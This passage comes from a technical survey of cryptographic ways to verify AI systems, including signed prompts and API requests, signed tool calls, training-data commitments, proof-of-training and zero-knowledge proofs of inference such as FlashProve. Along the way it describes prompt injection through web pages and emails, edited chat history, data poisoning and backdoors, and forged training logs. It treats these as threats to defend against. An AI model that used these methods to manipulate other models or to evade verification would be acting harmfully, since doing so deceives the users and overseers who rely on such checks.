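Duddu and He's record makes this possible in a simple case because it treats the fixed prompt and the changing inputs as separate items. The checker can require a particular hash for the prompt and let the inputs vary. The checker also needs to know which program combined them, since a bad program could add its own text. Hardware attestation can identify that program.

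Text from other sources can affect a model as strongly as the system prompt. A company that builds on someone else's model adds its own instructions. An assistant that searches the web or reads email adds what it finds to the model's input, and an attacker can hide instructions in those pages and emails. Most chat programs also resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so someone who edits that history can make the model appear to have agreed to something it refused. xAI said that in the July failure, upstream code exposed the model to extremist posts, and some of the instructions xAI quoted had never appeared in the published prompts. Checking the published file against an approved hash would not have revealed either problem.

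Requests also pass through middleware, meaning programs between the user's app and the model. A company may use middleware to fill in default settings, remove personal data or insert policy rules. The request the model receives may therefore differ a good deal from the one the app sent, for legitimate reasons.

### Signing at the API boundary

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to make these changes visible without special hardware. The AI service's response includes an extra signed field that links the request to the answer.

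A bank's app might send customers' questions to an AI company through two intermediate programs, the first of which adds the bank's instructions and the second a compliance rule. The app hashes its original request to get r₀. The first program signs a receipt stating that it changed the request with hash r₀ into one with hash r₁, and the second signs a receipt for the change from r₁ to r₂. The AI company checks the receipts and signs r₀, r₂, the receipts and the hash of the answer together. If an intruder alters the request between the two programs, the second receives text whose hash doesn't match r₁, and the chain of receipts breaks.

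To work with existing software, AEX converts each request to a standard form before hashing, because programs can write the same request with different spacing or field order. The app can choose whether the signature covers the whole request or only certain fields. If it names the fields, the record lists which were empty, so that middleware can't fill one in unnoticed. An app can mark the signed field as required, and a service that can't supply it should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. When an answer arrives a few words at a time, each piece goes into a running hash, which exposes missing or reordered pieces.

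The bank's app can compute r₀ but never receives the later versions of the request. It can determine who changed the request and under what policy label, but not what they added. Someone with a copy of the rewritten request, such as the bank's auditor, could compute r₂ and check it.

Guan states that AEX can't rule out a hidden prompt. An AI company could sign r₂ and then add a secret instruction before running the model, and every check would still pass. AEX therefore protects against dishonest or compromised intermediaries, but customers must trust the AI company as much as before. Guan suggests combining it with hardware attestation, which would let customers check the company's software too.

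The prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, which included altered requests and truncated answers. In 100 timed runs, the median time to verify a response was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of response. These figures come from one computer with a simple simulator in place of a language model, so they show that the checks are quick but not how AEX would perform between companies on a busy network.

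*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a smaller record, a receipt for services that decide whether to pass a request to a model. It contains the model's name, the policies applied, the decision and a hash of the request. The hash covers the request as it arrived from the caller, so it does not cover a system prompt that the service adds later. Chueayen lists other things the receipt does not prove, including whether the named model ran, when the issuer signed, and whether the issuer left some decisions out of the record. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal and not an adopted standard. It names a related draft, Attested Inference Receipt, that would combine the model's identity and hashes of the input and output with hardware evidence, much as Duddu and He do.

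### Signing tool requests and other text

An AI agent does much of its work through tools, such as a database or a payment system. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software. An attacker who can change the data passing between a model and its tools can redirect the agent without changing its system prompt.

*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution for Verifiable MCP and LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that signs each tool request. The program puts the request in a manifest, separates the fields meant for the user from those meant for the model, and adds a timestamp. It checks the manifest against a list of rules and signs it with a key held in a dedicated hardware device. Before the tool runs, the program verifies the signature and adds the manifest to a transparency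 log. It rejects manifests that are out of date or break a rule.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models and batches of 100 to 50,000 requests. It added less than 5% to the running time and rejected the expired and malformed requests they had inserted. They put more weight on its almost perfectly linear scaling, but they measured this by comparing the number of requests processed with the number submitted. That shows the system kept up with its workload but is weak evidence of its speed. They also report that 80% of verifications succeeded on average and that the system accepted nearly all valid requests. Both can be true if about a fifth of the requests were invalid.

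The scheme protects a request after the program has created it. If hidden text on a web page causes the model to request a payment that the rules allow, the program will still sign the request, so the rules matter at least as much as the signatures.

*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) describes an earlier check, made before a text enters the model's context. The writer signs the text, and a program verifies the signature against a list of trusted keys. An operator could, for example, use this to accept instructions only from its own staff. Tretyakov reports no tests.

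Such a check suits text with a known author, including system prompts, tool descriptions and the signed agent skills that NVIDIA distributes. It is much less suitable for web pages, customers' emails and users' questions, which almost nobody signs. Blocking all unsigned text would stop an assistant from reading most of these, so operators would have to let unsigned text through and mark it as less trustworthy. Models do not reliably give marked text less weight.

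### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers and operators have reasons to keep prompts private. A prompt may contain months of work that a competitor could copy, or reveal an unreleased product. It may also list tricks the assistant should not fall for, which would help someone planning to try them. xAI takes the opposite view, and its staff said in February 2025 that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

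System prompts often leak even when developers try to keep them secret. *System Prompts Leaks* includes prompts for recent models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and its maintainers update it as new ones appear. But a leaked prompt isn't reliable evidence of the real one, because a model can misquote its instructions or invent some. If the developer had published a plain hash of the prompt, anyone could check a leaked copy against it. If the developer had added a random number to the prompt before hashing it, only someone who had been given the number could do so. Developers who want to keep a prompt secret have good reason to add the number, but doing so also prevents the public from confirming a leak that the developer would like to deny.

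In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors show they were open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. It also directed the office to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. In its guidance that December, the office asked agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad answers, and let them request more detail.

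A vendor can therefore meet the order's requirement without giving the agency its prompt. If it does provide one, the document alone does not prove that the vendor's servers use that prompt, and the same is true of the files in xAI's repository. The order does not require vendors to prove this, or to sign a new version when they change the prompt.

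## Recording training data and checking a training run against the record

An auditor can read a system prompt in a few minutes, but not the trillions of words in a large training dataset. A developer can still use little more than hashes and signatures to keep records that show whether anyone changed the data after approval. Showing that the weights came from the recorded data is much harder. Researchers have worked on that problem since about 2020, and their methods now work on small models.

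### Committing to the data before training

To record a dataset, the developer splits it into files called shards, hashes every document, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, as transparency logs do with their entries. The developer signs the tree's root and publishes it, or gives it to an auditor, before training starts. The training program recomputes the root from the data on disk and stops if it doesn't match the signed root. The developer can later use an inclusion proof to show that one document was in the dataset without revealing the others.

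*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) gives a small example of the tampering this catches. Dahme trained a model to identify vehicles from recordings of traffic. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Those 48 were about a quarter of the truck recordings used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a small change would work on a common class. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, so the model's overall accuracy did not noticeably change, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

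In Dahme's scheme, each entry in the tree covers the label as well as the recording:

entry = H(identifier ‖ label ‖ H(audio) ‖ H(processed audio))

Changing one label therefore changes the root, and the program stops before it loads any data. But if the person who labelled the recordings had made the same 48 changes before the developer computed the root, the program would have accepted the data.

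A hash can reveal a change but can't undo it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend write-once storage, which physically or logically prevents anyone from overwriting a file, with copies in several locations. They also recommend regularly re-hashing the stored copies and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They admit that these measures slow developers down, and that companies won't adopt them widely until they become easier to use.

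### Logging filters, sources and synthetic text

Before training, raw text passes through many programs that remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material, and convert the rest into tokens. An approved dataset can therefore differ a great deal from the one that enters training, so the developer needs a record of each step in between.

Suppose a filter reads a shard with hash A, removes some documents and writes a new shard with hash B. The log entry would contain A, B, the filter's settings and a hash of the filter program. If the filter always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor who has the original shard can rerun the filter and check that the result has hash B. An employee who added a document to the new shard by hand would be caught, unless they also falsified the log and the auditor never repeated the step.

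Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace the filter with a less accurate version, or tamper with the data used to train it. They suggest planting known malicious samples to test whether the filter still removes them. They also want developers to keep filters secret, because an attacker who can study a filter can write text that gets past it. That secrecy limits how much of the log a developer can publish. The developer might publish only hashes, but an auditor would need the programs themselves.

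For text from the web, they recommend recording a stable address and the time of collection. Data bought from other companies needs its own chain of custody, and they say suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with the data.

The log should record which model wrote each sample of synthetic text. Researchers have found that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on its output, even when the output is unrelated to those traits. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs when both models derive from the same base model, as is common inside one company. If a developer later finds a backdoor in a model, it can use the log to find which datasets contain that model's output and which newer models trained on them. Without the log, the developer might have to discard all its synthetic data.

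### Poison that was already in the source

These records can't show whether a document was harmless when the developer collected it. If an attacker publishes poisoned text and the developer downloads it, the developer's log will accurately record where the text came from, but not that it was poisoned. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs that fetch data from the web. Such a program can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is right.

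The developer then depends on its filters. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poison would have to supply about 287 million tokens, out of a dataset of 100 trillion. The dataset size follows from a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens. Even the larger amount is only about 250,000 documents, which a well-funded group could plausibly publish.

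The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text. If it wrongly removed just 0.1%, it would discard 100 billion harmless tokens, and anyone reviewing the discarded text would find roughly one poisoned document in every 350. Banerjee and Aarne expect real filters to make this mistake much more often and to hurt the model's abilities by removing useful text.

Checking documents at random would be even less effective. At 1,150 tokens each, the training data would contain about 87 billion documents. An auditor who read a million would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and might not recognise one, since some poisoned text looks harmless even to a reader who knows what the attacker wanted.

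The records become more useful once someone has found a bad document, because the developer can then use them to find out how it got in, what else came from the same source, and which models trained on it.

### Re-running parts of a training run

A record of a dataset is of little use if the developer secretly trained on something else. An attested training job can link the data to the weights if the auditor trusts the chip. Alternatively, the auditor can repeat some of the training and check whether the result is the same.

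*Proof-of-learning*, a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, works this way. It was meant for settling who owned a model, or for checking that a contractor had done the training it was paid for. The trainer saves checkpoints W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and records the data and settings used between each pair. To check segment *i*, a verifier loads the checkpoint before it, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint after it. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), slightly simplified, the segment passes if

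d(Wᵢ, g(Wᵢ₋₁, dataᵢ)) ≤ ε

where g is the training procedure, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept.

The verifier has to choose the segments after the trainer has committed to the whole log. Otherwise the trainer could train honestly in those segments and cheat in the rest. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed doing this with a hash tree over the batches of training data. The trainer hands over data only for the segments the verifier picks, so most of the data stays private.

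Storage is a problem for large models. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like a record of the weights, data and settings at every training step, but concede that this would probably create a major bottleneck. A model with 5 trillion weights takes about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes. Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage, but repeating each segment between checkpoints then takes more computation. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single Merkle root and afterwards keeps only the segments drawn for checking, so it never has to store all the checkpoints from more than one pass at a time.

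Researchers began to adapt the idea for public oversight in two 2023 papers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that a verifier collect snapshots of the weights during large training runs and demand a "training transcript" for each, consisting of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The data and settings almost completely determine the weights, so if the verifier could reliably detect fake transcripts, the developer would have to reveal how it had really trained the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggested that a public trust could use proof-of-learning to check that a company had trained only on data from the trust. The verifier would also have to check the starting weights, because the company might have trained them on private data before the log began. Both papers recognised that companies would not want to reveal their data and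 weights.

### The chance of missing a tampered segment

Suppose a verifier repeats each segment with probability *p*, and that repeating a tampered segment always exposes it. If the trainer tampered with *k* segments, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is

(1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of segments repeated | 1 tampered segment | 10 tampered segments | 100 tampered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% missed | 90% missed | 37% missed |
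| 5% | 95% missed | 60% missed | 0.6% missed |
| 10% | 90% missed | 35% missed | 0.003% missed |

Random checks are therefore likely to catch a developer who trained on undeclared data for much of a run, but they would probably miss an insider who interfered once. Repeating 10% of the segments takes about 10% of the compute used for the original training. To have a 95% chance of finding a single tampered segment, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run, unless it had some other reason to suspect that segment.

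### Forged logs and proof-of-training-data

Researchers soon broke proof-of-learning. *SciCheck* notes that a dishonest trainer can make a log that passes the check with less computation than honest training takes. Some attacks exploited the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights, and others exploited its freedom to choose or reorder the data. Researchers also showed that different data can produce almost identical updates, so a log might pass even if it names the wrong documents.

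*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced a stricter goal than proof-of-learning, called proof-of-training-data. It should defeat even a trainer willing to use more computing power than honest training would take, whereas proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheats who use less.

Their first defence takes away the trainer's choice of starting weights and data order. Both come from a random seed that depends on every document:

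s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a random number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character of one document produces a new seed, and so a completely different training order. If a trainer made up a dataset after training, the order it required wouldn't match the saved checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues test for a match by measuring memorization, which is temporarily stronger for documents the model has just trained on. They subtract the model's error on a document from its average error on text kept out of training. This difference is usually greatest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, then shrinks. The verifier can look for this pattern in every segment without repeating any training. Testing 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

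The experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The memory test detected skipped data even when only 5% of a segment was missing. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. However, adding 5% more data of a different kind to one segment made the weights change by an unusually large amount. The verifier could therefore choose that segment to retrain, instead of relying on chance to find it, and confirm that something was wrong.

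Choi and colleagues list serious gaps in the method. It can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and it can't detect inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights, which are the changes that most concern anyone worried about a secret loyalty. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the data before training starts. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training. The verifier also needs access to the data, the weights and suitable hardware.

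### Why two training runs differ

Computers round most of their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and may add the parts in whatever order they finish. Another type of GPU may divide the sum differently. Each training step builds on the last, so these tiny errors grow, and two runs with the same data, settings and seed can end with different weights.

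A verifier can't simply compare hashes in that case. Choi and colleagues instead compare the size of the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment:

mismatch = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result and Wᵢ is the trainer's. The verifier needs a tolerance loose enough to accept honest runs, so small dishonest edits can also pass.

This noise comes from the order in which software and chips do their calculations. Choi and colleagues called it irreducible, but engineers can keep that order the same in every run. An exact check requires a run that can be repeated exactly. Banerjee and Aarne worry that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they want more research on deterministic training, which gives exactly the same weights each time.

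*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one use for such work. Several companies carry out the same training, and if their results differ, a referee can find the first step at which their checkpoints disagree and repeat only that step. A binary search can find it among a million steps in about 20 comparisons. The method needs only one honest company, but paying several companies to train the same frontier model would be extremely expensive.

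### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that training can be checked with little computation. Its system keeps a signed, append-only record of every update to the weights. Each entry contains a hash of the data used, a hash of the training program's other working values, and a short "sketch" of the weights before and after the update.

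Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow. The system first multiplies each table of weights, θ, by a fixed narrow table of numbers, Q, and then hashes the much smaller result:

sketch = H(θQ)

Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights will almost certainly change the sketch θQ. An attacker would therefore have to alter many weights at once to keep the sketch the same, and a change that large should be easier to catch by repeating the training step.

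The system also saves the compiled program that carries out each update. This program keeps no hidden information between steps, so running it again on the same inputs repeats the step exactly. During training, the system reruns a random 1% of updates on the trainer's own machines. An outside verifier only has to read the finished record, which one ordinary processor core can handle. The verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

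Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests on two GPUs, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It detected almost every attempt to add, remove or replace data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. They also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour while leaving its sketch unchanged, and the system detected every variant of this attack.

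These results are strong evidence that checking a training run is feasible in principle, but they don't yet show that it works for a frontier model, which trains on many thousands of GPUs. The tests spread the tampered data evenly across the run, which gives random checks the best chance of finding it. If only one update were bad, the system would usually not rerun it at a 1% sampling rate.

The more serious weakness is the program that signs the record. It runs on the trainer's machine, and its secrets are protected only by code that is deliberately hard to read. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the program. That is a strong assumption about a skilled developer that controls the whole machine, and a key protected by hardware would be more reliable. Their mathematical proofs instead assume a cryptographically secure link, which would be slower.

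### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that certain weights were trained on a dataset it had committed to, while keeping both the weights and the dataset private. The verifier would not have to repeat any training steps or trust a chip.

The developer first turns the training calculation into equations between whole numbers and commits to the values in them. The verifier asks random questions that would almost certainly expose false values. Much of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can test a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The developer usually generates the questions itself by hashing its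 earlier answers, so that anyone can check the proof later.

Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The developer must also account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, these calculations used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and they fitted on one 80 GB GPU only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

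*zkDL* (2023) described itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep networks. Liu and Sharma quote its proving time as under a second per update for 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, was much slower, taking about 15 minutes to prove one update of an image classifier of similar size.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used models of up to 13 billion weights, the largest in this work so far, but proved only the training of a small adapter. They left the main weights unchanged, and each proof covered one adapter update on one training example. Proving an update took two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the update itself, and preparing the commitments took another three to nine minutes. For the slowest model, 1,000 updates would take about nine days if each one needed new commitments.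 A verifier could check each proof in under four seconds.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the proving time to 17–31 seconds per update, though on several GPUs. It also ties the proof to a committed dataset and a set of rules, such as a limit on how much data may come from one source. If the trainer uses a forbidden example or skips an update, the proof fails. The system combines the proofs for a whole run into one, which takes about 0.2 seconds to check.

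| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training update | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | One training update | 10.1 million | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
| *zkLoRA* | One adapter update, one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One adapter update | Not stated in Xia and colleagues' comparison | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
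| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished model's score on a 512-token test | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds, plus commitments |

These systems are far from able to prove a complete frontier training run. If proofs made training a thousand times slower, a 90-day run would take almost 250 years on the same hardware, or need about a thousand times as much hardware to finish on time. Liang and colleagues call proving the full training of a large language model prohibitively expensive. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but published measurements are still far from showing this.

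Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something easier. The developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses some test text, so it can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves how well those weights predict the text. The amount of computation this takes does not depend on how long training took. They estimated how long the process would take by adding up separate measurements of each type of calculation on made-up numbers. The proof does not show what data the developer used, and a good score would not rule out a backdoor.

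*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. This is a privacy problem too, since developers often treat their procedures as trade secrets.

### Linking the records from data to answers

Some proposals would join these records into a chain. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* looks at how proofs for different stages of a model's life could fit together. Sharif (2026) proposes a simpler chain of signed statements in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*.

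In Sharif's design, the developer signs a data statement containing the Merkle root of the training data, then signs a second statement containing the hashes of the weights and the data statement. Further statements cover any quantized copy and each deployment, and every answer has a signature that refers to its deployment. An auditor can follow the hashes from an answer back to the data, checking a signature at each stage. The data statement can also record how much of the text was licensed and how many documents a poison filter flagged.

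The document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Its sole author, Sharif, works for a security company. This version, labeled "work in progress", came out in March 2026 and expired in October.

The design's weakest link is between the data and the weights. The developer's statement about the weights includes the hash of a dataset, but the design does not require anyone to repeat the training, prove it or run it on attested hardware. A developer that had trained on poisoned data could insert the hash of a clean dataset, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

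## Proving which model gave an answer

A valid signature on a model's file does not show that a remote service used that file. Customers see only the service's answers. The company running the service could save money by substituting a cheaper model, and an intruder could alter the text after the model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that people can't reliably identify a model from its output, however good the output is. Many customers also buy access through a routing service, which passes each request to one of several hosts, so a host they have never dealt with could swap the model.

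Auditors have the same problem, because their results mean little if the service runs a modified version of the model they tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, adds that developers want to detect tampering by insiders after deployment.

### How FlashProve works

In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released FlashProve. This open-source prototype produces a zero-knowledge proof that a particular set of weights gave a particular answer. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion weights.

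The provider first computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. This took 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The provider then answers requests as usual. Afterwards, separate hardware repeats the calculation for a request, records each multiplication, rounding and other operation, and turns the record into a proof. The customer's computer runs

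Verify(commitment, input, output, proof)

and gets yes or no. It needs neither a GPU nor the weights. The proof hides the weights and all the intermediate values, but the model's general design has to be public.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB and took about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Customers also download about 6.5 MB once for each commitment.

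Part of the speed comes from the model's design. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In many of its layers, a small router picks one of 128 blocks of weights, called experts, to run on each token alongside a shared expert. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active for any token, and FlashProve proves only the calculations that took place. It also proves that the router picked the right expert, since otherwise a provider could use any expert it liked. The program loads the weights into the GPU a piece at a time, so one 80 GB GPU is enough if the server has about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

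Batching accounts for much of the rest. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, reports that one proof made alone took about 58 seconds, while 24 made together took 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each. Larger batches add little further speed. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a size the developers flagged as unreliable on an 80 GB GPU.

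Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running an 8-bit version of the model normally on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular serving program. According to 孙, the comparison counted only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input all at once. Writing an answer one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio may be lower for requests with long answers.

This is still a large improvement. VerInf, an open-source system, produced the only earlier proof for the same model. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, and the proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a single DGX Spark, which is much less powerful than a server with an H100, so only part of the difference in proving time is due to better methods. But hardware can't explain why the new proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

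### What a FlashProve proof covers

Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, including the prompt. The system prompts of many commercial assistants are longer than that on their own. One use Anthropic imagines is proving that a model spent a million tokens searching a software patch for flaws without finding one. At 110 tokens a second, that would take one GPU about two and a half hours. But the search would have to be split into about a thousand separate short requests, which is a poor way to look for a subtle bug.

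In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the answer. The team also tried checking every token in the answer and found no measurable difference in proving time. This is plausible because the program has to work through the whole request either way. The speed is 110 tokens a second, or about 39 if only the answer tokens checked are counted.

The test confirmed that the committed model gave the chosen token its highest score. Chat services usually choose at random among the likely tokens to vary their answers. A provider can make these choices checkable by committing to the random seed in advance, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026) assume in *Hollow-LLM Attack*.

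Arithmetic is another restriction. The team took a published version of the model with 4-bit weights and converted its calculations to whole numbers, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers and round differently. If two tokens have almost the same score, the two versions may choose different ones, and an honest provider's answer will then fail the check. A provider who wants every proof to succeed has to serve the whole-number version. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that even a single ordinary service can give different answers to the same question when the model is set to always take the highest-scoring token.

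The customer also gets the proof after the answer, so they may act on a reply that an intruder has altered before the check fails. The check can't undo a leak of secret information either. Because Verify takes the whole input, the checker needs the system prompt or, if the system supports it, a commitment to the prompt.

A successful check ties the answer to the committed weights, but someone still has to connect those weights to an approved model. An evaluator can do this by requiring proofs during testing. If a customer's proofs later verify against the same commitment, the customer is using the model the evaluator tested. Publishing the commitment in a transparency log would make it harder for a provider to give the evaluator one commitment and customers another. Gong and colleagues add that committed weights may need much less computation than the model's advertised size implies, so a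 valid proof isn't evidence of size.

Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a company's chips were serving approved models and not training new ones. However, 孙 points out that a proof shows that the declared work happened but can't rule out training elsewhere at the same time.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the release as "intermediate progress". That seems fair, given the short requests and the cost.

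### What the Lean proofs guarantee

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest provider can convince the verifier, and soundness means that a dishonest one has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

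The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ for everyday use. It gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof, but such tests might not reveal a bug that only an unusual forgery would exploit.

Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A person has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the team intended, and Pogorelec reports that the release includes a visual tool to help with this. The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could make proofs of true claims fail or leak information about the weights.

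### Other proof systems

Most earlier work used far smaller models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved a GPT-2 calculation in under 25 seconds, which they report is 185 times faster than a system published the year before. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that the larger system zkLLM takes under 15 minutes per proof on models of up to 13 billion weights.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) disputes how complete these results are. It describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as handling only particular parts of the calculation. Its own system covers every token the model generates. That system proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and reached 1,855 a minute when several machines shared the work.

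*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately. Each proof comes with hashes of the layer's input and output, and the checker confirms that each layer's output hash matches the next layer's input hash. Different machines can then prove different layers at once, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 KB. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width, and projects that proving all of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes if one GPU worked through the layers in order.

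Wang also proposes that an auditor with little time check only the layers where errors affect the output most. On GPT-2, checking half the layers this way covered 65% of the model's measured sensitivity, against 54% for layers picked at random. This could catch careless substitution, but a provider who guessed which layers the auditor would skip could change those. Wang accepts that full security requires checking every layer.

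| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per proof | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds per proof | – |
| NanoZK | One layer, a sixth of GPT-2's width | 94 seconds, without a GPU | About 2 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
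| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |

The teams used different hardware and counted different things. DeepProve's figures are for generated tokens, so the closest FlashProve figure is the 39 reply tokens a second, or about 2,300 a minute. FlashProve reached that speed on a model with over a hundred times as many active weights as the standard GPT-2. All of these systems prove how a model was used. Proofs of training, which have to cover every update to the weights, are much further from practical use.

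### Cheaper checks for public weights

Much of the cost of a zero-knowledge proof comes from keeping the weights secret and making the proof short. A customer who rents a server to run an open-weight model doesn't need the secrecy. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, take advantage of this. (Their system shares its name with Meta's model, on which they also tested it.)

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a table of weights, M, by a list of numbers, x, to get a new list, y. Checking the result by repeating the multiplication would defeat the purpose of renting a server. A much older trick is to choose a random list r and test whether

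(rM)x = ry

Suppose M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). The correct y is (17, 39). With r = (2, 3), both sides equal 151. If the server claims y is (17, 40), the right side becomes 154 and the customer knows something is wrong. A wrong y could pass only if the errors canceled for that r, which is very unlikely when r comes from a large range of numbers.

Computing rM takes as much work as computing y, so the trick alone saves no work for a single multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues encode M in advance so that an error in one number of y would spread to many places. The customer needs to check only a few places, chosen at random. Anyone can confirm that the encoded version is right, because the weights are public.

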